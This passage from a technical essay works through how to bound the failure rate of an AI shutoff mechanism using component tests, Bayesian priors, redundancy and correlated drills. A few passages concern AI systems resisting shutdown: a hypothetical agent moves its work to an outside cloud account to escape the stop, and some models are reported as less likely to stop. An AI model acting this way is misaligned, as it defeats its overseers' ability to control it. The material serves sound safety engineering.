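A developer can run a *partial chain*, a test of several stages joined together. Sixty clean tests of each neighbouring pair of stages (detect and authorise, authorise and send, and so on) would put a 95% ceiling of about 5% on all failures that arise within a stage or between two neighbours. But some faults span more than two stages, such as the earlier mismatch between the alarm's product names and the command system's code names. The authorisation stage sits between the alarm and the command system and passes on whatever name it receives. Someone who tests authorisation and sending as a pair will probably write an order with the correct code name, so the pair will pass.

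The longest chain of stages that is practical to test may be the complete procedure, run on a small scale. Monitoring picks up a planted event, the person on duty authorises the stop, and the command goes to fifty machines that no customer uses. The first such test would expose the naming fault. Tests like this would miss faults that appear only at full scale, such as the command that fails above 2,000 jobs. The developer would still have to argue that the procedure works at that scale, but that is a much smaller question than whether the stages work together at all. Staff time would be the main expense, and twenty or thirty such tests a year seem feasible.

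*Interface contracts* are written statements of what each stage hands on and what the next stage needs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a safety architecture for AI agents on this principle. It has three layers, which check the agent's plan against instructions and policy, then against the state of the world, and finally during execution. What each layer guarantees has to satisfy what the next one assumes. The probability that all three work is then an exact product, with no assumption of independence:

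P(first works) × P(second works, given that the first did) × P(third works, given that the first two did)

Many component tests therefore measure the wrong rate. An engineer who tests the sending stage with tidy orders written for the test learns how often the stage works on tidy orders. The product should instead use the stage's success rate on the orders that the authorisation stage actually produces, including those an anxious manager dictates over the phone at night. The developer can get closer to this rate by saving each stage's output during full tests and using it as the input for component tests of the next stage.

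A contract for the shutoff also needs a time budget. If every stage passes when it finishes within 15 minutes, all 300 component tests can pass even though the whole shutoff takes 75 minutes and exceeds its 60-minute limit. Limits of 10, 25, 5, 8 and 12 minutes for the five stages add up to 60, and all stage times recorded in the drills fall within them. Even with a time budget, the contract covers only the requirements someone thought to include.

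*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see how the rest of the chain responds. An engineer might delay the order by ten minutes, send it twice, or replace a model's name with an outdated one. Fault injection is good at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the engineer chose the faults. It can also measure how well the developer's checks work. If colleagues plant 20 mismatches between stages and the checks catch all of them, the checks miss at most 14% of mismatches of that kind, at 95% confidence. The developer still has to judge how many mismatches there were to begin with, and whether the real ones resemble the planted ones.

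The remaining step is to look for things that several stages share. Component tests usually take place when the shared services are working, so a cause that disables three stages at once may never appear in any stage's test records.

| Shared by several stages | What could go wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The command console and the confirmation records lose power together | Run both on the backup supply alone |
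| Credentials | An outage of the login service locks staff out of the alarm, the console and the records | Block the login service for the test accounts and try to complete a stop |
| Staff | The only person who can authorise a stop is also the one who investigates alarms | Remove that person from the exercise without warning |
| Network | The stop command uses the same connections that the shutoff is about to cut | Cut the connections first and see whether the command still arrives |

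Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how engineers of aircraft and nuclear safety systems deal with this in the design. The engineers divide the system into regions that keep a fault from spreading, and they try to keep the critical parts few and simple. A shutoff with its own power supply, login and network has fewer shared causes to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that even the best methods of searching for hazards can miss some. An analyst who has gone through the whole list may reasonably put the interface term at a few percent. Because that figure is a judgement, the developer should state it separately from the 4.9%.

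### Whether component results for AI agents add up

Several publications from 2026 argue that evidence about components is especially weak when the components are AI agents. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on checking such systems. They argue that many failures come from the way planning, memory, tools and people work together, so testers need to examine whole sequences of actions. They think component tests, contracts and fault injection are useful within a limited scope, but that none of them alone justifies a claim about the system from results about its components. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature and note that evidence from deployed agents is still scarce.

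Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) makes the argument formally. It proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone, so safe components do not guarantee a safe system. The smallest example needs only three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. The proof cannot show how often safe components make an unsafe system, which a developer would need to know to estimate the interface term.

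These arguments support the algebra above and add a reason to expect a larger interface term when agents are involved. In the shutoff, the detection stage may use a model to judge what other models are doing, and the models being stopped can react. Suppose an agent notices the first machines going down and moves its work to a cloud account outside the company. The stop command would pass its component tests, and so would the test that cuts off a machine. The shutoff would fail only because of what the agent did between those steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a sandbox, in their operating configuration, and letting them interact over many rounds. For a shutoff, this would be another kind of partial chain.

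The parts of the shutoff that send a command and cut the power are ordinary engineering, so decades of experience with component tests apply to them. The results of those tests still count as evidence when the system being shut off is an AI.

### Combining both kinds of test in one model

A Bayesian analysis can combine component tests with full tests. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) reviews such methods, mostly with applications from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where full tests of some systems are scarce or impossible.

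In one of their examples, a system works only if all three of its components work. The data are 20 tests of each component and 10 tests of the full system, each run until failure. They assume that every component's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that can describe both parts that wear out and parts that fail early. The system's reliability at any age is the product of the three component reliabilities at that age. The parameters of the three curves come from common prior distributions, so the results for one component also slightly inform the estimates for the others. A computer program then draws many sets of parameters in proportion to how well they fit the prior and all 70 results, and the spread of these draws gives the posterior.

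The system's posterior was narrower than any single component's, although the system had only 10 tests. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the component tests helped, but that the gain was smaller than they would expect from 60 more full tests, or even from 20. This is consistent with the Lindstrom-Madden result, in which 60 tests per stage are worth 60 full tests, because that result concerns the upper bound after a clean record, whereas Wilson and colleagues ran every unit until it failed and estimated a whole curve. They give no figure for the gain, so the example supports only the general point that component tests help most when full tests are few.

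Multiplying the component reliabilities leaves out the interface term. Another of their examples includes it by replacing the strict chain with a *Bayesian network*, which gives the system a probability of working for every combination of working and failed components. In this example, the system works only 90% of the time when all three components work, which amounts to an interface term of 10%. It also works 30% to 50% of the time when exactly one component has failed. They fix these probabilities in advance, but note that an analyst can instead give them distributions and update those with the data.

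Stage priors need care because together they imply a prior for the whole chain. Giving each of k stages a uniform prior implies an average system reliability of 1/2^k before any tests. With five stages that is about 3%, so an analyst who chose uniform priors to be neutral has unintentionally assumed that the shutoff hardly ever works. Wilson and colleagues also give the stage priors that make the prior for the whole chain uniform. The table applies both sets of priors to the example shutoff, with its five full tests and sixty component tests per stage, and then adds an interface term.

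| Assumptions before any test | Average pfd | 95% upper limit on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior for each stage, no interface failures | 7% | 13% |
| Uniform prior for the whole chain, no interface failures | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Uniform prior for the whole chain, and another for the interface term | 16% | 40% |

Whether the analyst includes an interface term changes the upper limit by a factor of nine, so readers of a Bayesian reliability figure should check for that term first.

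Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, explains how to update such a model with the results of full tests. If every full test succeeds, the analyst simply credits each component with the same number of passes. If a full test fails and nobody knows which component was responsible, the analyst cannot tell which one to mark down. Botts recommends a simulation instead:

1. Draw a reliability for each component from its current distribution and multiply them to get the system's reliability.
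2. Simulate the full tests with that reliability.
3. Keep the draw if the simulated number of successes matches the real one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are thousands of draws left. They form the posterior.

This is exact and easy to program. But Botts multiplies the component reliabilities without an interface term, which could mislead the developer of a shutoff. Suppose one of the five drills had failed for an unknown reason. With the second set of assumptions in the table, the average pfd would rise from 1.5% to only 3%, because the 300 clean component tests outweigh the one bad drill. With an interface term, it would rise from 16% to 29%. The second answer is more sensible. If the stages are as good as their records suggest, they were unlikely to cause a failure in five drills, so it is natural to suspect that something went wrong between them.

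*Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2024) combines component and full-system test results without a prior, by finding the reliabilities that make the observed results most probable. The paper applies this method to an aircraft-missile system and a reactor's coolant injection system. For the example shutoff, which has no failures of any kind, the estimate is 100%, so only the confidence limits would be informative.

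### A second shutoff

A developer that cannot prove one shutoff reliable enough may build a second. Suppose each has a true pfd of 5% and either one can stop the models. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of demands, a twentyfold improvement. If they always fail on the same demands, both fail on 5% of demands and the second shutoff adds no protection.

The *Fréchet bounds* give the full range of possibilities when only the separate failure rates are known. For two mechanisms with failure rates p₁ and p₂:

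- The chance that both fail lies between p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p₁ and p₂.
- The chance that at least one fails lies between the larger of p₁ and p₂ and their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater).

If two shutoffs each have a pfd of 5%, the chance that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. It would be zero if, for example, one failed only by day and the other only at night. The chance that at least one fails is between 5% and 10%.

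The same dependence can therefore make a chain of steps more reliable but a backup less effective. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calculates the effect for two steps that each fail 5% of the time, using a correlation measured in an AI agent. If both steps have to succeed, the failure rate drops from 9.75% under independence to 8.33%, because the steps tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If one step is a backup for the other, the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%.

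Failures can be much more strongly correlated when agents share a model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 in one test of two agents. At that correlation, two shutoffs with a pfd of 5% would both fail on 4.6% of demands. Using a different model for one of the agents reduced the correlation in all six comparisons. It made no consistent difference whether the different model came from the same vendor or another one, though the experiment included only one model of each kind. A developer whose two shutoffs both use AI monitors should at least use different models for them.

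Engineers often describe this kind of dependence with a *common-cause fraction*, the share of each mechanism's failures that come from causes disabling both. If the fraction is β and each shutoff has a pfd of p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each shutoff has a pfd of 5%, a common-cause fraction of 10% gives a 0.7% chance that both fail, nearly three times the figure for independent failures. A fraction of 50% gives 2.6%. When the common-cause fraction is above about 5%, shared causes contribute more than coincidences, so making either shutoff more reliable without reducing the shared causes will achieve little.

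The developer can't measure the fraction from a few drills. To show directly that both shutoffs fail together on no more than 0.25% of demands, it would need about 1,200 tests of the pair with no failures, so the fraction has to come from experience with similar systems or from a list of what the two shutoffs share.

Component tests support a weaker claim that doesn't require independence. Suppose the second shutoff also has five stages with sixty clean tests each. The pair fails only if at least one stage of each shutoff fails, and any such combination has had at least 120 tests in total. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula then gives an upper bound of ln(20)/120, or 2.5%. Adding the second shutoff therefore halves the bound, whereas multiplying two bounds of 5% would have suggested a twentyfold reduction. Like the 4.9% for a single shutoff, the 2.5% excludes interface failures and any shared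 cause that was absent during the component tests.

A pair of shutoffs fails at least as often as any stage they both rely on. *More Agents, More Reliable* (2026) makes this point about three AI agents whose answers go to a program that takes a majority vote. However many agents the designer adds, the system fails at least as often as the voting program does. Similarly, if two shutoffs wait for the same alarm and monitoring misses 3% of the events that call for a stop, the pair fails on at least 3% of demands, even if everything after the alarm works perfectly. Under the formula, the shared detection stage would need 120 clean tests to support the 2.5% bound, while each duplicated stage needs only 60.

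The best second shutoff is therefore as different from the first as possible. If the first relies on an AI monitor and a software command, the second might rely on facility staff who watch network traffic through separate equipment and can open the circuit breakers by hand. This backup would probably be slower and cruder, and its pfd might be 10% instead of 5%. If the two shutoffs had no shared causes of failure, both would fail on only 0.5% of demands, compared with 2.6% for two copies of the better shutoff that share half their causes of failure. The developer should also hold drills in which the organisers disable the first shutoff without telling anyone, because a backup is useful only if somebody notices in time that the first attempt has failed.

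## Using prior evidence without overstating it

The five full tests leave the upper bound on the example shutoff's pfd at 45%, mainly because that calculation assumes nothing about the shutoff beforehand. But the engineers have read the code, chosen the circuit breakers and perhaps built similar systems before. A Bayesian analysis can use this knowledge, but someone first has to turn it into numbers, and it is easy to choose numbers that imply more knowledge than anyone has.

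### What can justify belief before a full test

Design analysis is the most familiar source of prior evidence. An engineer looks for every way a stop command could fail to arrive and checks that something prevents each one. This analysis is more convincing for a simpler design, because the engineer has fewer possible failures to overlook.

A *formal proof* gives stronger evidence about a small part of the mechanism. It shows mathematically that a program meets its written specification for every possible input. The developer might prove that the command program always sends the order to every machine on its list, but the proof would not show that the list is complete. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) treats mistakes in the specification and in the proof tools as separate sources of doubt, so even a proved program could still be wrong.

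The development process is weaker evidence than many safety standards imply. Careful reviews and strict coding rules probably reduce the number of faults, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, find no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions keeps the probability of failure on demand (pfd) below a particular figure. Fewer faults do not guarantee fewer failures, because a program with one fault that users meet every day fails more often than a program with ten faults that they almost never meet.

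The record of other devices is useful if they are similar to the one being tested. If the same team has built six shutoffs that worked for years, that is a reason to trust the seventh, unless it is more complicated or controls a different kind of system. The most similar device is usually an earlier version of the same shutoff, but the developer has to justify believing that the new version is no worse.

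The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 10,000. In the early 1990s, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, experts could not agree that the development process, testing and code analysis supported this figure strongly enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and the code analysis, and extensive testing supported it after they had licensed the reactor. But it was unclear how confident they had been in that figure, or how confident they needed to be.

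### Why a complete prior claims too much

To apply Bayes' theorem in the ordinary way, an assessor needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of pfds. A good design review might justify 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 1%. It gives no reason to think that a pfd between 0.2% and 0.3% is more likely than one between 0.3% and 0.4%, but a complete prior must include a probability for each of these ranges and for every other range.

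The invented details can change the result substantially. Suppose two assessors are both 90% sure that the pfd is at most 1%. The optimist puts the 90% on a pfd of 0.1% and the other 10% on a pfd of 2%. The pessimist puts the 90% on exactly 1% and the other 10% on 18%. After five passes, the optimist calculates a 0.3% chance that the shutoff will fail on the next demand, and the pessimist 1.7%. Their answers differ by a factor of six even though they read the same design review and saw the same drills. A default prior such as the uniform or Jeffreys prior only hides the problem, because it fills in the details by convention.

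Asking a more experienced expert may not help. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in safety software sees only a few products, and rarely learns the true pfd of the good ones. Medical statisticians can often base a prior on earlier patients, but *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) notes that comparable data on safety-critical software are usually scarce or missing.

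### One belief and the worst prior that fits it

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, the assessor states only what the evidence supports and accepts the worst result consistent with it. There are four steps:

1. State a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 1%.
2. Consider every prior that agrees with this belief.
3. Update each prior with the test results, and find the one that gives the worst answer to the question being asked.
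4. Report that answer.

There are infinitely many priors, but nobody has to try each one to find the worst. If the question is how likely the shutoff is to fail on the next demand, the worst prior allows only two possible pfds. Bishop and colleagues proved that spreading the probability over more values can't make failure more likely.

The probability of failing on the next demand is the average, or expected, pfd under the assessor's beliefs. Let y be the stated limit (1%) and x the remaining doubt (10%). Before any test, the worst prior puts the 90% at the top of its range, on a pfd of exactly 1%, and the 10% on a shutoff that never works. The expected pfd is then

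y(1 − x) + x = 0.009 + 0.1 = 10.9%

The result can never be lower than the doubt, so someone who was 90% sure of a 1% failure rate can't get a figure below 10%. At Sizewell B, some of the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. By this formula, the assessor would have needed 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000 to do so before any testing.

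Test results change which prior is worst. Once the shutoff has passed a drill, it can't be one that never works, so the 10% has to go on some lower pfd, z. If z is very high, five passes are strong evidence against it and little of the doubt survives. If z is close to 1%, the doubt survives but does little harm. The worst z lies in between, at the value that makes this expression largest after n passes:

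[y(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x]

For five passes, the worst z is about 18%. A shutoff with a pfd of 1% passes all five drills 95.1% of the time, and one with a pfd of 18.1% passes them 36.9% of the time. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 90% and 10% gives weights of 0.9 × 0.951 = 0.856 and 0.1 × 0.369 = 0.037. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights give a 4.1% probability that the shutoff is the bad one, down from 10%. The expected pfd is 0.959 × 1% + 0.041 × 18.1%, or 1.7%.

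| Full tests, all passed | Pfd that carries the 10% doubt in the worst case | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 52% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 60 | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The first pass removes about two-thirds of the worst-case expected probability of failure on demand (pfd), while the forty tests from the twentieth to the sixtieth lower it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. It can never fall below 1%, because the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at that value. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that a pfd is at most 0.05%. The worst-case expected pfd is then 1.05% before any test and 0.057% after fifty passes.

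The 1.7% is consistent with the 45% bound because it is an average and depends on a strong prior belief. That belief is generous for the example shutoff. At 90% confidence, the sixty clean component tests of each stage support a ceiling no lower than 3.8%, and even that ignores interface failures. If the assessor could justify 90% confidence only in a pfd of at most 10%, the worst-case expected pfd would be 19% before the drills and 10.6% after them.

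The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the first two drills helped persuade her of the 90%, only the other three can go into the formula.

### Gross failures and fine claims

A regulator may instead want to know the probability that the pfd is below some limit, and the worst prior for that question is different. The 90% stays at a pfd of 1%, but the 10% now goes just above the limit, where the tests have the most trouble detecting it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the general result. With the same starting belief, the worst-case probabilities for the example shutoff are as follows.

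| Claim | Before any test | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfd at most 50% | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Pfd at most 20% | 90% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Pfd at most 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| Pfd at most 5% | 90% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Pfd at most 1% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Five passes make it very unlikely that the shutoff fails half the time. But in the worst case, even five thousand passes would add nothing to the confidence that its pfd is at most 1%. The worst case assumes that if the pfd is above 1%, it is about 1.0001%, and a shutoff with that pfd passes drills almost exactly as often as one with a pfd of 1%.

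This last row is extreme because the worst prior places both possibilities right next to the limit. Under most complete priors, each pass would raise confidence in the 1% claim a little, but as with the default priors, how much would depend on the shape of the prior, which the assessor couldn't justify.

The drills are still valuable. After five passes, an assessor with the 90% belief can be 95% sure that the pfd is at most 15%. Twenty passes lower this limit to 4.6%. Without the belief, the corresponding confidence bounds are 45% and 14%.

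### Belief that there is no relevant fault

Some parts of a shutoff may be simple enough that the designers got them completely right. A *probability of perfection* is the assessor's probability that a mechanism has no fault that could make it fail in its intended use, and therefore has a pfd of exactly zero. A circuit with untidy wiring and a misspelled label can still be perfect in this sense.

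A claim of perfection might suit a circuit that cuts the power as soon as it stops receiving a signal. It would be odd for the whole example shutoff, which depends on a manager answering the phone. Evidence of good design and careful checking also supports a claim of perfection more naturally than it supports a particular pfd, because a proof or a strict review is meant to leave no faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo note that such efforts might succeed for simple products.

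Suppose the assessor is again 90% sure that the circuit's pfd is at most 1%, but is also 50% sure that it is zero. In the worst case, the remaining 40 percentage points of that 90% are all on a pfd of exactly 1%. After five passes in representative tests, the worst-case expected pfd is 1.1%, compared with 1.7% without the belief in perfection. It is 0.6% after twenty passes and 0.4% after sixty. It can now fall below 1% because a perfect circuit is more likely to produce a long run of passes than one that fails 1% of the time.

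The fine claim can now gain support too, though slowly. Worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most 1% rises to only 90.3% after five passes, and reaching 99% takes about 300. Confidence in perfection hardly rises, because in the worst case the 40 points belong to a pfd so close to zero that no test could reveal it. Five passes then raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 50.2%, and no number of passes can raise it above 56%. Zhao and colleagues consider this worst case too conservative to be very useful in practice.

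A belief in perfection is more useful for predicting a long period of operation, because a perfect mechanism never fails however many demands it faces. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the worst case for an assessor who states only the probability of perfection. If that probability is 50% and the mechanism has passed some number of tests, it has at least an 83% chance of handling the same number of further demands without a failure. If the probability is 90%, the chance is at least 97%. The belief also applies to a new demand profile, provided the same kinds of demand can arise and call for the same responses, since a mechanism with no relevant faults responds correctly to each kind however often it arises.

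A developer shouldn't rely only on evidence that a mechanism is probably free of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that is 90% likely to be free of catastrophic faults but would fail on 1% of flights if it had one. Few people would board that aircraft, so a developer also needs evidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) would be tolerable if the mechanism did have faults.

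It also helps to have a backup that is probably perfect, meaning free of relevant faults. If the main shutoff has a pfd of 5% and there is a 10% chance that the backup has a relevant fault, both fail on at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of demands. Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to Littlewood and Rushby. It does not require assuming that the two fail independently, because it allows for a faulty backup that fails every time the main shutoff does. The developer still has to argue that the main shutoff is no more likely to fail on a given demand if the backup contains a fault. This is easier to defend when different people designed them, but a shared misunderstanding of what a shutdown requires would invalidate the argument.

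### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the result of one drill does not affect the chance of passing another. Five drills in the same month, with the same staff and a similar workload, may provide little more evidence than one. The tool used to check for running copies of the model may also miss some of them, which would make every drill look like a pass.

Salako and Zhao describe such dependence with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknown quantities, the pfd p and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do passes. The chance of n passes in a row is

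(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]^(n − 1)

A shutoff with a 20% probability of failure on demand (pfd) has a 33% chance of passing five independent drills. If the probability that a failed drill is followed by another failure (λ) is 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring drills, the chance of passing all five rises to 52%. If λ is 100%, every drill repeats the result of the first, so the chance of passing them all is 80% regardless of the number of drills.

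Correlation between the drills raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After five passes, the bound is 45% if the drills are independent, 71% if their correlation is 0.5, and 95% if they are perfectly correlated, the same as after a single pass.

An assessor seldom knows the correlation, so Salako and Zhao treat it as another partial belief. The assessor states how probable it is that the results are positively correlated, and the calculation allocates that probability in the way that lowers confidence most. For the example shutoff, suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 1%, and gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and none to negative correlation. The table shows the worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most 10%.

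| Full tests, all passed | Tests certainly independent | 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 93.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 49.5% |

For five drills, this small doubt lowers confidence by only 1.5 percentage points. Further passes then raise confidence less than they would without the doubt, and after about twenty-two they start to reduce it, because a very long clean record starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. A shutoff with a pfd of 1% would pass 300 independent drills only 5% of the time, while one with a pfd just above 10% would pass them all about 90% of the time if every drill repeated the first.

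The expected pfd shows the same loss. With the 5% doubt, its worst-case value after five passes is 2.7% instead of 1.7%, and fifteen more passes leave it at 2.7%. A developer with this problem should vary the staff, workload and method of confirmation before running more drills.

The fall towards zero comes partly from the worst prior, which does not allow a good shutoff to be better than 1%. If the assessor has some belief that the shutoff is perfect, confidence keeps rising towards a limit short of certainty. Salako and Zhao show that this limit is about 93% for an assessor with a 70% belief in perfection and a 5% belief that test results are positively correlated. The remaining doubt is whether the shutoff is perfect or the tests are all alike, which more of the same tests cannot settle.

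A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), starts instead from a complete, continuous prior for the pfd and leaves only the dependence partly specified. Its example has three assessors who are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a nuclear protection system has a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000. Each gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative. As the number of tests without failure grows, their worst-case confidence at first almost matches the result for independent tests, then rises more slowly, peaks, and falls towards zero. The assessor who starts with the most confidence stays close to the independent result for longest. Negative correlation, in which passes and failures tend to alternate, makes no visible difference when every test is a pass.

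The companion paper requires the assessor to justify a complete prior, which is very hard to do, while *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* requires only a statement like the 90% belief. It also covers records that include failures. A few isolated failures early in a long test programme can eventually leave the assessor more confident than a clean record would, because they show that the tests are not all repeating one result. This takes a very large number of later passes, so it doesn't help a developer whose shutoff has failed one drill in five.

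Doubt about whether tests are independent affects large test programmes the most. Salako and Zhao consider a case with 100,000 passes in which the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the system is perfect. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.0047%. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, that upper limit rises to 10%, about 2,000 times higher.

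The model is simple and can't represent every way that drills may depend on one another. It links each test directly only to the one before, and always with the same strength. Two drills six months apart might share an approver who wasn't involved in the three between them. Salako and Zhao also mention software updates and stressful periods that recur at certain times. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about how quickly independence can fail than as a correction to apply to five particular drills.

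### Predicting the next demands

A developer may care less about the pfd than about whether the shutoff will work every time it is needed over the next few years. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that it will, given any number of passes and failures. They assume the tests are independent and let the assessor state probabilities for several ranges of the pfd.

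For the example shutoff, with the single 90% belief and five passes, the worst-case probability that it succeeds on every demand is 93% over the next five demands and 56% over the next fifty.

Cautious assumptions about the prior can greatly increase the number of tests required. Salako and Muhammad ask how many demands a program must handle before it has about a 99% probability of handling the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then find the worst prior that gives the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of pfd. With that prior, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divide the ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 passes therefore came from details of the uniform prior that nobody had justified. If one demand fails, the total required rises to 9,229 with the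 uniform prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 in the worst case.

A single belief of this kind is also too weak to support a useful worst-case estimate after a failure. Suppose the example shutoff had failed one of its five drills. The assessor was 90% confident that the pfd was at most 1%, and in the worst case all of that 90% was on a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Only the 10% doubt remains, and it could all lie close to a pfd of 100%. The worst-case probability of future success is then zero, even though the shutoff passed the other four drills.

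Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the assessor gave no evidence against it. They recommend stating at least three ranges, with good evidence that the probability of failure on demand is low but not zero. A developer should do this before the first drill, since it can't know that every drill will succeed.

### Is the starting belief any better than a guess?

The 90% is a judgement, and the method doesn't check it. The method is conservative only about what the assessor left unstated. If the design review was careless and the right figure was 50%, the reported worst case is too optimistic.

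| Starting confidence that the pfd is at most 1% | Worst-case expected pfd before testing | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

One reply is that the judgement is now a single visible number, which is easier to question than the shape of a curve. A regulator can also run the calculation backwards. If the expected pfd must be no higher than 2% after five passes, the assessor needs a starting confidence of at least 86%, and they can then discuss whether the evidence justifies it. Testing also reduces the disagreement between assessors who start with different confidences. The worst-case results for starting confidences of 50% and 95% differ by a factor of eight before any drill, about four after five drills and about two after twenty.

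These replies make the judgement easier to examine but don't make it right. All four rows also depend on the assumption that 1% is a sensible figure to have any confidence in, and no row falls below it. An assessor should therefore report the starting belief and the reasons for it next to every result, and also give the 45% bound for readers who don't accept that belief.

The opposite complaint is that the worst priors are absurd, because nobody believes that the pfd must be either exactly 1% or exactly 18%, and the 18% changes to 5.9% if the developer runs twenty drills instead of five. Salako and Muhammad answer that the stated 90% represents what the assessor believes, and the two-point prior only shows how bad the answer could be without contradicting that belief. The prior also has to change with the question. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking the worst prior for one measure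 and using it to calculate a different one, because a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. For example, if the prior allows only a perfect shutoff or one that never works, a single passed test proves that the shutoff is perfect.

An assessor who finds the worst prior unbelievable can rule it out by stating a further belief. Zhao and colleagues call this *pruning*. The assessor discards the kinds of prior that her original statement allows but no reasonable person would hold, then takes the worst of the rest. She might, for instance, reject any prior that puts a lot of probability on a few isolated values.

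The assessor has to decide which priors to reject before she sees the test results. If she discards a prior afterwards because the result was embarrassing, she is adjusting her beliefs to get the answer she wanted. The developer of the example shutoff could have her write down the 90%, the reasons for it and any priors she rejects, and give the document to someone outside the team before the first drill.

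## Carrying evidence across design upgrades

The example shutoff's five passes put a 95% upper bound of 45% on its pfd only if all five drills tested the same shutoff against the same AI system. Few developers could claim that neither changed over a year of drills. After every upgrade, someone has to decide how much the earlier drills still count as evidence.

### Restarting the count or pooling it

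Suppose that after the third drill, the developer rewrote the software that sends the stop command. If it restarts the count there, the current version has two passes and the upper bound is 78%. If it changed something between each drill and the next, the current version has one pass and the bound is 95%. A developer that makes a significant change every two months and holds a drill every ten weeks will never get the bound below 95%.

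If the developer pools all five drills, it keeps the 45% but has to assume that the rewrite did no harm. The first three drills can't support this assumption because they came before the rewrite, and the last two support it only weakly. A fault that made the shutoff fail on half of all demands would have had a 25% chance of going undetected in both.

Restarting wastes evidence, though. The rewrite did not change the alarm, the approver or the circuit breakers, so the first three drills are still informative about them. Pooling doesn't always favor the developer either, since failures caused by a serious fault would still count after the developer had removed it.

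A new AI model counts as an upgrade too, even if the shutoff's code hasn't changed. The new model may run on more machines, start more agents or leave different traces in the records that the alarm depends on. If the shutoff relies on the model's cooperation, changing the model can greatly affect reliability, because some of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested were much less likely to stop than others.

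### A failed drill, a repair and a pass

Suppose the shutoff passes two drills, fails the third, and passes two more after a repair. The developer could report any of three results.

| What the developer counts | Record | 95% upper bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Every drill | 1 failure in 5 | 66% |
| Only drills since the repair | 2 passes in 2 | 78% |
| Every drill except the failure | 4 passes in 4 | 53% |

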